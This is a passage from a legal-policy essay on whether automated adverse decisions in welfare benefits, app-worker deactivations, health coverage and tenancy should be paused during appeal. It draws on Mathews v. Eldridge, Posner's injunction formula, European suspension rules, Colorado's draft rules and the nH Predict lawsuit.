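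A different exception affects people who challenge the software's rules. Services can stop before the final decision if the hearing shows that the only issue is law or policy. A patient who says she never received the 2,400 disputes a fact, so her care continues. If she admits she received it but argues that the agency shouldn't count the sale of a possession as income, she may lose her care while the agency considers the point. She has weaker protection in the second case, even though her argument could help thousands of other people. The exception makes sense for a budget cut that plainly applies to everyone, but it works badly when the dispute is whether the software applies the law correctly.

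In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require a hearing before disability benefits stopped. Congress later provided for continued payments anyway. If the Social Security Administration decides that someone's health has improved enough for her to work, she can keep her benefits until an administrative law judge has ruled. She normally has 60 days to appeal, but to keep the payments she must appeal and request them within 10 days of receiving the notice, unless she has a good reason for the delay.

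If Joan loses, she has to repay what she received during the appeal. She can ask the agency to waive the debt, and it will consider this if she appealed in good faith. If she kept her benefit through a five-month appeal, lost and got no waiver, she would owe 4,500. Repaying that at 90 a month would take more than four years.

Joan might therefore reasonably turn down a pause if her case were weak. To judge its strength, she has to know about the deposit, so a notice with only the words "undeclared income" isn't enough.

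### Notice for app workers and patients

Private companies can have similar duties. Seattle's ordinance on deactivations, in force since January 2025, covers app-based workers such as food couriers. A company must normally give a worker 14 days' notice before it closes her account. She has 90 days from the notice to challenge the closure through an internal procedure, and the company must respond within 14 days.

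The company's reply is due by the end of the notice period only if the worker files her challenge at once. Suppose a courier receives notice on 1 June and files her challenge on 6 June. Her account closes on 15 June, but the company can reply as late as 20 June, so she may have five days without income even after the two weeks of work the notice gave her. But she gets those two weeks even if she never challenges the decision, which helps people who can't manage an appeal but need time to find other work.

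The company doesn't have to give advance notice in cases of egregious misconduct, which includes endangering people and deliberately causing economic harm. A company shouldn't have to keep sending out a courier who has assaulted a customer, but a fraud flag is also an accusation of deliberate economic harm. If a company can rely on the flag alone, workers the software accuses will lose the notice period.

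If an American health plan has approved a course of treatment and then wants to cut it short, it must tell the patient early enough for her to appeal and get an answer before the treatment ends. Rules under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, require most plans to continue coverage until an internal appeal is over. There is an exception if the plan itself changes or ends.

Suppose an insurer approves 30 days in a rehabilitation clinic, and on day 12 its software predicts that the patient will be well enough to leave on day 17. The insurer has to keep paying while she appeals, because it approved 30 days. If it had approved only 17, she would need an extension, and the insurer would not have to pay for the extra days during an appeal. An insurer can therefore avoid most of this duty by approving treatment one week at a time.

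When a patient urgently needs an extension of approved treatment, the rules provide a fast ruling instead of a pause. If she asks at least 24 hours before the approved treatment runs out, the plan must answer within 24 hours, and it must decide an urgent appeal within 72 hours. Fast appeals in Medicare, the federal programme for older people, also provide a quick ruling rather than a pause. This works well if the reviewer can get the medical records in time, but a three-day ruling based on the insurer's summary might only confirm the software's prediction sooner.

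### Automatic suspension in Germany and a judge's order in the Netherlands

In Germany, objecting to an administrative decision usually suspends it, as does a lawsuit to set it aside. Lawyers call this *suspensive effect*. A person normally has a month to object, and she doesn't have to ask for the suspension or show that she is likely to win.

The rule that an objection suspends a decision has large exceptions. It does not apply to demands for taxes or other public charges, or to urgent police orders, and other statutes can exclude further kinds of decision. An authority can also order immediate enforcement in a particular case, but it must explain in writing why that case can't wait. Courts expect reasons specific to the case, so an agency that uses the same paragraph for every automated decision risks having a court set the order aside.

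Joan would probably fall under an exception. German social courts have their own procedural code with the same general rule, but under the statute on basic income support for jobseekers, an objection does not suspend a decision to withdraw or reduce that support. She would have to ask a social court to restore the payments. If the agency also demanded repayment of 2,700, her objection would normally suspend that demand.

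The German employment agency can also stop unemployment insurance payments before it issues any decision, if it learns of facts that end a person's entitlement. It then has two months to revoke the earlier award or pay what it withheld. Suspensive effect doesn't help during those months because there is not yet a decision to suspend. The parents had much the same problem when HMRC opened an enquiry and stopped their Child Benefit.

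Under Dutch law, by contrast, an objection doesn't suspend the decision unless a statute says so. A person has six weeks to object. Once she has objected, she can ask a judge for provisional relief, but she has to show that the matter is urgent. Judges don't usually treat a loss of money as urgent unless it causes a financial emergency. Joan would need to send in her bank statements and the landlord's letter about her unpaid rent.

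Suppose 100 people in each country object to decisions that the general rule covers, and 10 of them are also able and willing to go to a judge. The German rule pauses all 100 decisions, unless the authority acts to prevent it. The Dutch rule pauses at most 10, because the other 90 people never reach a judge. The advantage of the Dutch rule is that the judge can look at each case and refuse a pause to someone with no real argument.

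A court stay can still be very effective. In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid received, and many people's hours were cut sharply. Several sued. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm to cut the plaintiffs' hours while the case continued. The plaintiffs had described going without food and lying in soiled clothes, and the court agreed that money could not repair this later. The plaintiffs had legal aid lawyers, but others in the programme may not have had a lawyer.

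### Milder measures, held money and compensation

A decision-maker can also reduce the harm without suspending the whole decision. If a delivery company suspects that someone else is using a courier's account, it can ask her for a photograph before each shift instead of blocking her. A bank that suspects fraud can stop large transfers but let the customer's rent payment go through.

Britain has applied this idea to Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people who are too ill or disabled to work. Claimants whom the department finds fit for work can receive a basic rate of the benefit while a tribunal considers their appeal. For years, they first had to request an internal review and received nothing while they waited for it, so they could run out of money before the payments started. In 2020 the High Court ruled that this was a disproportionate obstacle to reaching the tribunal.

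If the dispute is about a fixed sum, a third party can hold it. Landlords in England must protect a tenant's deposit through an approved scheme. Under one version, the scheme holds the money throughout the tenancy. Under the other, the landlord keeps it but must pay any disputed part to the scheme within 10 days if the scheme tells her to. This would also work if software had assessed the damage from photographs. It would not help Joan, who needs her 900 for rent and can't spend it while someone else holds it.

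Compensation leaves the whole risk with the person until the appeal is over. It can be adequate if she has savings and her loss is easy to calculate. A courier who lost 700 in wages can prove it from her earlier earnings, and the company can pay her that amount with interest. She will find it much harder to put a figure on a missed medical appointment, or on high-interest debt she took on because no bank would lend to her.

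### Rights to contest a decision without a pause

Most of these rules come from older law on benefits, insurance and public administration. The newer laws that let people contest automated decisions usually don't mention a pause.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a way to contest a decision but does not specify what happens to that decision while the challenge is pending. Article 22C of the UK GDPR lists safeguards in more detail but doesn't include a pause either, even though a complex request can take three months under the ICO's draft guidance.

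The EU's Digital Services Act makes larger online platforms accept complaints for at least six months after they remove a post or suspend an account. They must handle complaints in a timely way and reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint is justified. They don't have to restore the account while they consider the complaint.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, is closest to the Seattle ordinance. If an automated system takes or supports a decision to suspend a worker's account, the company must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. It has two weeks to answer a request for review. If the decision infringed the worker's rights and the company can't put it right, it must offer compensation. A courier who earns 100 a day could lose 1,400 before she gets an answer, whereas in Seattle she would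 normally have worked during those two weeks.

Article 18 is the closest the GDPR comes to a pause. A person who disputes the accuracy of her data can require the organisation to restrict its use of that data while it checks. Joan could try to stop the agency from using the bank record, for instance to calculate another score. But the decision would stay in force, so her payment wouldn't restart. The agency can also continue to use the data for reasons of important public interest, and would probably argue that fraud control is one.

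An organisation can grant a pause voluntarily even though these laws don't mention one, and national courts can generally order interim measures to protect rights under EU law. In practice, though, most people are in the position of the Dutch claimant and need a judge to order a pause. Someone who has lost access to a social media account is unlikely to go to court over a complaint that should take the platform a few weeks to resolve.

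### Colorado's stay clause

The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* contained two clauses about pausing adverse outcomes. The first covered human review: "Where possible, an Adverse Outcome must be stayed pending Meaningful Human Review." The second required a pause, again "where possible", "pending correction of incorrect Personal Data" that the software had considered.

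Both clauses would have required the company to pause the outcome, so the person would not have needed a judge. Neither clause required her to request the pause separately or to show that she would probably win. In this respect, they were closer to the German rule than to the Dutch one.

The draft did not define "where possible", which makes the pause clauses hard to interpret. The right to a human review applied only where it was "commercially reasonable", and the draft listed factors for judging this, such as cost and company size. Because the pause clauses used a different phrase, a company would have found it hard to refuse a pause just because it was expensive. Its lawyers would have replied that "where possible" must have some limit, since almost anything is possible at some price.

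Harm is easy to pause in some cases. In one of the draft's examples, a bank tells a customer that it will send his credit card debt to collectors on a stated date, and the bank can simply wait. A landlord who has refused to renew a lease can let the tenant stay for another six weeks, but probably not if the landlord has already signed a contract with someone else. A landlord who wanted to avoid the pause would therefore have a reason to sign quickly.

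The timing was also a problem, because a company could send its notice up to 30 days after the decision. Suppose a company ends a customer's energy subsidy on 1 March and notifies her on 31 March. She asks for a review on 1 April, and the company has 45 days, until 16 May, to finish it. If "stayed" means only that the company must do nothing further, the clause is useless to her, because the subsidy has already gone. If it means that the company must restore the subsidy during the review, she gets it back for about six weeks. The second reading fits the purpose of a pause much better, but the draft did not say which was meant, or whether she would have to repay the subsidy if she lost.

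The correction clause paused the outcome until the company corrected the data. But a correction doesn't change the decision, so the company still has to decide again, and on a literal reading the pause could end before it does. The clause also referred to "incorrect" data, and whether the data are incorrect may be the whole dispute. If the company can wait for proof before it pauses anything, the pause may last only the few minutes it takes to change the record.

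It is uncertain how much of this survived. National Law Review reported that the October draft still required companies to pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected data. Its summary also covered human review but mentioned no pause there. The department may still have kept that clause, since a short summary for employers leaves a lot out. National Law Review's later summary of the rules adopted on 19 November covered correction and human review but mentioned neither pause. The August wording is therefore not a reliable guide to the final law, and anyone seeking a pause in 2027 would need to check the adopted text.

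If only the correction clause survived, a tenant refused a lease renewal because of another man's rental history could still ask for a correction, and the landlord would have to pause the refusal if possible. But the right to correction doesn't cover scores or predictions, so a tenant whose records were all accurate would have to ask for a human review. The landlord could let her flat to someone else before the reviewer finished.

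Even the tenant with the wrong record might have trouble getting it corrected if the landlord doesn't hold the data. The October draft gave a company 15 days to tell him which other companies held it and how to contact them. Crenshaw objected that 15 days was too short to trace every supplier and asked for 45. The tenant would then have to get the correction from a data broker. If the pause lasts until the broker acts, the landlord has to wait for a company she can't control, and if it ends sooner, the tenant may lose his home because the broker was slow. The landlord could avoid the problem by deciding again without the disputed record.

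The deadlines in the adopted rules would keep any pause during a review fairly short. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a company has 10 days to confirm receipt of a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review. A landlord, for example, would delay a new tenancy by about six weeks but would normally still receive rent from the current tenant.

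A tenant couldn't do much if the landlord ignored the pause, because only the attorney general can enforce this part of the law. National Law Review reports that until 2030 he generally has to give a company notice and 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, if it can still be fixed. That is longer than the 45-day review, so the tenant could be out of her home well before any lawsuit began. Knowing and repeated violations are exceptions, which should discourage a large landlord from ignoring pauses as a policy.

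### Refused applicants

Pausing a decision preserves what a person already has, so it does little for someone who has been turned down. Priya, the applicant ranked 43rd of 87, still has no job if the employer suspends its rejection, and Omar still has no loan if the bank suspends its refusal. A pause also doesn't give a patient a treatment that her insurer has never approved.

This makes pauses somewhat unfair to newcomers. A tenant who appeals against the end of her lease can stay in the flat, while an applicant whom the same software rejects for the flat next door gets nothing from a pause, even if his case is stronger. Protecting people who already receive something may also make it harder for others to get it. Justice Black, who dissented in *Goldberg*, feared that agencies would investigate new claimants exhaustively before paying them because stopping the payments later would be so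 difficult.

An applicant needs a different kind of measure, one that either stops someone else from taking the opportunity or gives her part of it provisionally.

German public employers normally can't undo a civil service appointment, so before making one they must tell the unsuccessful candidates and then wait, usually for two weeks. A candidate can use that time to ask a court to block the appointment. EU law has a similar rule for large public contracts. After choosing a bidder, the authority must wait at least 10 days before signing, or 15 if it didn't send the decision electronically. If a losing bidder asks for a review in that time, the authority can't sign until the reviewing body has at least decided whether to keep the contract on hold.

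A private employer could do the same for Priya, but waiting would also hurt the candidate it had chosen, who might have given up another offer. With 77 rejected applicants, successive appeals could keep the job open for months. Borrowing from the procurement rule, the employer could set one short period in which everyone must object, then deal with all the objections together. Ten days is enough for Priya only if she learns at the start that software ranked her and on what basis. Colorado allows notice to arrive 30 days after the decision, which is far too late.

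Provisional admission is a better solution where there is room for one more person. The "stay-put" rule in American special education law keeps a disabled child in her current placement while her parents and the school district argue about it. If she is applying to a public school for the first time and her parents agree, the school must take her until the dispute is over. This is possible partly because the district has to educate her somewhere.

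A university that provisionally admitted Leila, the pupil with the failing grade in chemistry, would take a greater risk. If she lost her appeal in November, she would have to leave after two months of study, with fees and rent to pay. If the course was full, the university would also have had to refuse someone else. It could instead hold a place for her for the following year, which would be less risky but would delay her studies by a year.

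Interim payments are possible when early signs suggest that a claim is good. In the United States, a person who is refused disability insurance may win her appeal before an administrative law judge. If further review by the Social Security Administration then delays the final decision for more than 110 days, the agency has to start paying her. It can't demand the money back if the final decision goes against her, unless she obtained it by fraud. Some applicants for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for disabled and older people with very little money, can get up to six months of payments while they wait for a first decision if their disability seems clear enough.

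Neither rule would help an applicant who has just been refused and has only her own word that the software was wrong. An interim payment would also make little sense for Omar, because if the bank lends him the full amount while it reviews the refusal, it can't easily get the money back. It could instead keep the interest rate on offer until the review is over, or lend him a small part of the sum. If he needs the loan to buy a flat and the seller will wait two weeks, he mostly needs an answer within that time, and a 45-day review will be too late even if he wins.

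## When a pause is justified

American courts have two tests that help in judging whether the benefits of a pause outweigh its drawbacks. The test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 disability case, suits people designing procedures for thousands of cases. The other test, a formula from a dispute over surgical staplers, suits a judge deciding a single request.

### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

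George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when a state agency concluded in 1972 that he had recovered. He could have a hearing, but only after the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court had to decide whether due process entitled him to one beforehand. In its opinion, which the Social Security Administration reprinted among its own rulings, the Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose and for how long
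- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would cost

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It accepted that more than a year could pass between the last payment and a decision after a hearing, and that this might cause significant hardship. But disability benefits, unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, did not depend on financial need, so a recipient might have savings or other income. The Court also thought that an earlier hearing would prevent few mistakes, because most cases turned on written medical reports. Before stopping payments, officials already explained their reasons, let recipients see the whole file and accepted new evidence.

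As for the government's interest, the Court expected most people to demand a hearing if payments continued until then, and doubted that the government would recover much from those who lost. The cost might eventually come "out of the pockets of the deserving", since the money for any welfare programme is limited. Justice Brennan, who dissented, pointed out that because of the wait, a lender had already foreclosed on Eldridge's home and the family had lost its furniture, leaving him, his wife and their children to sleep in one bed.

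Joan has a stronger case than Eldridge had. She gets her benefit only because her income is low, so she is unlikely to have much else to live on. She also had none of the safeguards that reassured the Court, since nobody told her about the deposit or let her see the file before the payment stopped. But a receipt for a car is easy to check on paper, so the Court's reasoning doesn't clearly entitle her to a hearing in advance. It might only require the agency to write to her about the deposit and wait two weeks for an answer, which would cost far less than a hearing and would have been enough in her case.

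The Court was designing a rule for the ordinary case, and said that rare exceptions should not determine it. This makes the three factors useful for automated decisions, because an agency can measure how often its software's flags are wrong before it decides what must follow one. The factors are less helpful to a judge deciding a single application.

### The injunction formula

A small manufacturer of surgical staplers tried to drop its distributor in 1985, and the distributor asked a court to keep the contract going until the trial. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reasoned that a judge in this position has to act before all the evidence is in and should therefore choose the course that minimises the cost of being wrong. He put this as a formula. Applied to appeals, it favours a pause when

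*P* × *H(appellant)* > (1 − *P*) × *H(decider)*

*P* is the chance that the appeal will succeed. *H(appellant)* is the irreparable harm to the person if there is no pause and she turns out to be right. This includes an eviction in the meantime, but not money that she will get back later. *H(decider)* is the irreparable harm to the decision-maker if it has to pause and turns out to have been right, which in a benefits case is mostly the money it can't recover. Each side of the formula is therefore the harm from one kind of mistake, multiplied by the chance of making it. Rearranging the formula shows that a pause is justified if *P* is greater than *H(decider)* divided by the sum of the two harms.

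Suppose Joan's review takes three months. If the agency wrongly stops her benefit, she loses her flat and borrows at high interest, which leaves her 6,000 worse off even after she receives the arrears. If the agency wrongly continues to pay, it spends 2,700 and recovers 40%, so it loses 1,620. The threshold is 1,620 divided by 7,620, or about 21%.

Now suppose the review takes one month. Joan falls behind with the rent but keeps the flat, and her harm is 1,000. The agency pays 900 and fails to recover 540. The threshold rises to 540 divided by 1,540, or about 35%.

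| | Three-month review | One-month review |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to Joan if the agency wrongly stops paying | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Agency's loss if it wrongly continues to pay | 1,620 | 540 |
| Chance of success above which a pause pays | 21% | 35% |
| Expected cost without a pause, if her chance is 30% | 1,800 | 300 |
| Expected cost with a pause, if her chance is 30% | 1,134 | 378 |

With a 30% chance of winning, Joan should get a pause if the review is slow but not if it is fast, because her harm grows faster with the wait than the agency's does. When the wait triples, the sum the agency pays also triples, but her harm is six times as large because the landlord has evicted her by then. If both harms grew at the same rate, the chance of winning needed to justify a pause would not depend on the length of the wait.

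Speed also matters more than the pause in this example. Even the worse choice in the one-month system costs 378, a third of what the better choice costs in the three-month system. An agency with a limited budget might do more good by hiring reviewers than by paying people while they wait, provided the faster reviews are still good enough to find the receipt.

Nobody will know that Joan's chance of winning is exactly 30%. A judge can only estimate it from the file. An agency can estimate it better because it can look up how often similar appeals have succeeded. If one faulty rule produced all the decisions under appeal, that success rate may be a better guide to Joan's chance than her own papers.

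### What the formula leaves out

Posner wrote that his formula only expressed the usual considerations more clearly and was not a new legal standard. Other lawyers were not convinced. Linda Mullenix's *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (1987) called his attempt to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice". Judge Will, writing separately in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, found the formula "intellectually diverting" but agreed with the result because he thought the traditional standards still applied.

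Courts' standards can be stricter than the formula. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required anyone seeking a preliminary injunction to show that they are likely to succeed. A claimant with a 25% chance of success would have trouble meeting that test, even if she stood to lose her home. The formula is therefore more useful for writing rules on automatic pauses than for predicting what a federal judge will order.

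It also doesn't account for who bears a loss, so 1,620 counts the same whether Joan loses it or an agency with a budget of billions does. It seems reasonable to give her losses more weight, within limits, because, as the Court pointed out in *Mathews*, money the agency fails to recover may be money that another claimant doesn't get.

Joan's poverty affects both sides of the formula. A missed payment would hurt her more than it would hurt someone with savings, but the agency could also recover less from her if it kept paying and she lost. Similarly, the distributor's loss in the stapler case was irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and could not have paid damages after a trial.

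Some harms also have no price. The 6,000 has to cover the eviction itself, the nights on a friend's sofa and the fear of the next letter. A judge who put Joan's harm at 3,000 would grant a pause only if her chance was above 35%, while one who put it at 12,000 would need only 12%. Two sensible people could easily choose those figures, so the formula can't settle a close case. It is more useful when the two harms are so far apart that any plausible figure gives the same answer.

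### Objections to pauses

The most common worry is that people will appeal only to delay. The Court in *Mathews* expected this, and more people probably do appeal when appealing keeps their payments going. Suppose that 100 people appeal without a pause and 50 win. If an automatic pause attracts another 100, of whom only five win, the success rate falls from 50% to 27.5%. By the figures in Joan's case, a pause for everyone would still be justified if reviews took three months, but not if they took one month. An agency that wants to discourage appeals for delay should therefore start by shortening its own queue, since people gain little from a two-week delay.

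It could also quickly screen each appeal and end the pause if it finds no arguable ground. This is fair only if it has already explained to people the case against them. A fee for losing would deter people who misuse appeals, but also people like Joan, who can't afford the risk.

Fraud and danger to other people are better reasons to refuse a pause. Posner allowed for harm to third parties, which a judge can add to either side. Suppose an app company blocks a courier after a customer reports an assault. The block costs him 3,000 in wages, and another assault would do harm worth 50,000. He would need a 94% chance of winning his appeal to justify a pause. But if a guilty courier has only a 5% chance of attacking someone in the next two weeks, the expected harm is 2,500 and the threshold falls to 45%. Companies that refuse every pause on safety grounds usually haven't estimated that chance.

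Cases of suspected fraud need the same care. The fraud score under appeal can't by itself justify refusing a pause, so an officer should first have other evidence, such as a false document.

Backlogs are harder to manage when software produces decisions in bulk. Suppose an agency sends out 20,000 decisions in a week, 5,000 people appeal, and its reviewers can handle 500 appeals a month. The last person waits ten months. If the agency pauses its decision during that time, it pays her 9,000 before it finds out whether it owed her anything. Otherwise, she goes ten months with no income because the agency sent out more decisions than it could review. A longer queue strengthens her case for a pause but also increases the agency's bill. The agency chose how many decisions to issue, however, and the bill gives it a reason to issue fewer or hire more reviewers. It can also check its weakest flags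 before acting on them.

The remaining objection is that a pause can hurt the person it was meant to help. If Joan loses after three months, she owes 2,700. The formula includes the part the agency never recovers but leaves out the burden on Joan of repaying the rest. An agency could let her choose a smaller payment during the appeal, limit later deductions or waive the debt. If waivers meant the agency recovered nothing from people in her position, the threshold for a pause would rise from 21% to 31%, which is still low enough to include many appeals that deserve a hearing.

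### Business objections in Colorado

Colorado's August draft would have required companies to pause an adverse outcome "where possible" during a correction or a human review. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, called this potentially "highly disruptive". His examples were a lender having to suspend a credit denial and a landlord having to delay a lease non-renewal during the 45-day period. He also expected the requirement to slow hiring at companies that make many decisions.

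The lender is a weak example, since suspending a refusal doesn't oblige the bank to lend. The landlord has a real complaint, but the loss is often small. Suppose a new tenant would pay 100 more a month. A 45-day delay would cost the landlord 150, while an unnecessary move would cost the current tenant 3,000. A pause would be justified if the tenant had more than about a 5% chance of winning the appeal. This could change if the tenant had stopped paying rent.

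Crenshaw wanted the rules to exempt decisions that are operationally infeasible to pause or that are time-sensitive. Exempting time-sensitive decisions would exclude many of the cases in which a pause matters most, because a decision that is urgent for the company is often urgent for the person too. He also asked for the option to extend the 45-day limit in complex cases that require an audit of the software. That request is fair on its own, but it conflicts with his argument against pauses, because a longer review strengthens the case for suspending the decision until the review ends.

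His best point is that a person could ask for a correction, lose, send another document and ask again, and each request could start a new pause. Crenshaw proposed a reasonable limit on successive requests about the same decision. One pause per decision would be sensible, with an exception for evidence that the person could not have sent earlier, for instance because the company had only just disclosed the record.

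### nH Predict and the wait for care

Deciding when a pause is justified is especially difficult in health care, because large sums are at stake, the harm may be physical and a few days can determine the outcome. The best-known American case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth, the country's largest private insurer for Medicare patients.

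*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a piece in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes software that compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and produces a number of days. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the software to override doctors. They also allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals but only about 0.2% appealed.

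UnitedHealth disputes this account and describes the tool as merely a guide, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The article also repeats a claim by the health news site STAT that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. If that is true, a human signed each decision but had little freedom to depart from the estimate.

The 90% figure is the success rate among the 0.2% who appealed. It can't be taken as the tool's error rate, as it is in many posts online, because those who appealed may have had unusually strong cases. But it is the right figure to start from when deciding whether to pause a decision during an appeal. If nine in ten appeals succeed, a pause is justified unless the insurer stands to lose more than nine times as much as the patient. The success rate might fall if coverage continued automatically, since more people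 would then appeal. Even at 50%, a pause would be justified whenever the patient's harm was greater than the insurer's, and a frail person who goes home too early can be harmed very badly.

Official figures on a related kind of refusal support the same conclusion. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined refusals to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities. In its summary of the report, PALTmed (2026), an association for long-term care professionals, says insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals. Appeals took six days on average, and 17% took ten or more, according to AHCA/NCAL's *ICYMI*, a statement from the nursing home industry.

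Suppose a place in such a facility costs 400 dollars a day and the insurer has to pay for it during a six-day appeal. If the appeal fails and the insurer recovers nothing, it loses 2,400 dollars. If the appeal has a 95% chance of success, provisional admission is justified when waiting would do the patient more than about 126 dollars' worth of harm. Six days in a hospital bed without rehabilitation would probably do more harm than that.

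### What the courts have decided about nH Predict

UnitedHealth tried to end the lawsuit partly by arguing that the patients should have finished their appeals first. Its lawyer said in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Motions Hearing* (2024) that the patients admitted they had not done so, and that one question was whether *Mathews v. Eldridge* excused them. In that case, the Supreme Court let Eldridge go to court without finishing his appeals because later payments could not fully make up for the wait.

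Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued in February by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, granted UnitedHealth's motion only in part. He excused the unfinished appeals because of the threat of irreparable injury and because he accepted, at this early stage, that further appeals would have been futile. Two contract claims survived. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* explains that they concern UnitedHealthcare's descriptions of its decisions, which mentioned clinical staff and physicians but not artificial intelligence. Some of the patients say they paid up to $70,000 for care in the meantime.

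On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in a patients' lawsuit over AI coverage denials. Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that she granted at least part of the patients' request in six of seven categories. The documents may show how naviHealth built the AI tool and whether the company meant it to replace doctors' judgment. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence based on insurance rates filed with regulators. The patients objected in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the deadline had passed over a year earlier.

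No court has yet decided whether the tool wrongly cut off anyone's care. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set 6 December 2027 as the approximate date by which it should be ready for trial. By then, more than five years will have passed since Lokken's insurer stopped paying. A lawsuit on this timetable may bring compensation and change how insurers use such tools, but it can't pay for a patient's next week of rehabilitation.

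The government has set one limit in the meantime. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but they may not end care based on that prediction alone and must consider the patient's own condition. This helps patients who appeal, although they still have to do so very quickly.

### Medicare's fast appeals

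When a private Medicare plan wants to stop paying for a stay in a nursing facility, it must normally give the patient at least two days' notice. She can appeal to an outside organisation until noon on the day before coverage ends. The plan must then explain its reasons in detail by the end of that day, and must show that ending the coverage is correct. The reviewer should decide by the end of the day after it receives the information it needs.

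Suppose the notice arrives on Monday and Wednesday is the last day of coverage. If the patient appeals by noon on Tuesday and everyone meets the deadlines, she has an answer on Wednesday evening. A pause is barely necessary because the ruling comes before the harm. This takes the lesson of Joan's one-month review to an extreme, but the deadline is hard to meet for someone who is 85 and recovering from a broken hip. Having so little time to read a letter, find help and make a call may partly explain why so few people appeal.

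If she loses, she can ask the same organisation to reconsider. It has up to 14 days to answer, and coverage doesn't continue while she waits. At 400 dollars a day, she would risk up to 5,600 dollars by staying in the facility, and many people would go home instead. The case for a pause is therefore much stronger at this second stage than at the first, although her chance of success is probably lower because a reviewer has already ruled against her.

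Medicare is more generous to patients who dispute their discharge from hospital. If a patient appeals by the end of her planned discharge day, she generally doesn't have to pay for the extra time in hospital until noon on the day after the reviewer's decision. This is a true pause, and it costs little because it lasts only a day or two.

Winning an appeal may not protect a patient for long. It cancels one end date, but the plan can then send a new two-day notice. Plans need some freedom to do this, since patients recover and a ruling from the start of the month may be out of date by the end. But suppose a plan sends four notices in a month and the patient has a 90% chance of winning each appeal. She keeps her coverage only if she wins all four, and if the rulings are independent, the chance of that is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. So she has about a one in three chance of losing coverage, even though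 each notice was very probably wrong. Her family also has to meet four appeal deadlines.

A simple rule would prevent most of this. After losing an appeal, the plan could send another notice only if it named something that had changed since the ruling, such as the patient now being able to climb stairs. A new software prediction based on the same facts would not count.

### Prior authorisation in the WISeR pilot

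In January 2026, a six-year pilot called WISeR brought AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, the part the government runs itself. It had rarely required doctors to get approval in advance. In six states, private technology companies now use software to check requests for selected treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators and knee surgery for arthritis. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, but the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent.

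The pilot's design reflects the formula in one respect, by excluding emergencies and treatments that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. Waiting should therefore do less harm in the remaining cases, but someone who waits a month for a nerve stimulator may still spend that month in severe pain.

The patient has nothing to pause, because the treatment hasn't started. She can't formally appeal yet either, because a refusal in advance is not a decision on a claim for payment. That right begins only when the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay for it. The doctor can resend the request with more evidence any number of times, which may well solve a problem such as a missing scan. If the dispute is about whether the treatment is necessary, somebody has to risk paying for it to get an independent ruling. A doctor may ask the patient to agree in writing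 to pay if Medicare doesn't, and a patient on a small pension will often have to decline.

A quick external ruling would help a patient who has been refused surgery, but continued payment would not. Provisional approval would also help if her doctor could show that a delay was harming her. The government would then sometimes pay for unnecessary surgery, which also harms patients, so provisional approval should probably be limited to low-risk treatments.

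### When the harm comes before the inquiry

In its 2025 travel-data checks, HMRC stopped parents' Child Benefit before asking them anything, so a pause during an appeal would have come too late. After the errors became public, HMRC apologised and changed the process to give parents a month to reply before suspending payments.

The formula suggests that it should have done so from the start. Roughly 14,000 families, 59% of the suspended claimants, proved eligible. The true share may be higher, since some eligible parents may never have replied. The benefit for one child was then about £113 a month. If HMRC could recover half of what it paid to ineligible families during a month's notice, it would lose about £56 on each of them. Notice would then be worthwhile if a missed payment did an eligible family at least £39 of harm on average. Overdraft charges and a few hours on the phone could easily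 come to that.

HMRC could not have known the 59% figure in advance, but it could have written to the first few hundred parents without stopping their payments and counted how many had never left. This small trial would also have shown that the payroll check, which HMRC had moved to the end of the process, was worth doing at the beginning.

The broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of which concerned the use of AI. Staff had relied partly on a detector that estimates how much of an essay AI wrote. The university said the reported numbers were overstated. But it said it had dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigating, and acknowledged that some investigations had taken too long. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

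One final-year nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her of cheating. During that time her transcript showed "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs. She did not get one, and she believed the transcript was part of the reason. Nobody had found that she cheated, but an employer who read those words could easily have assumed it.

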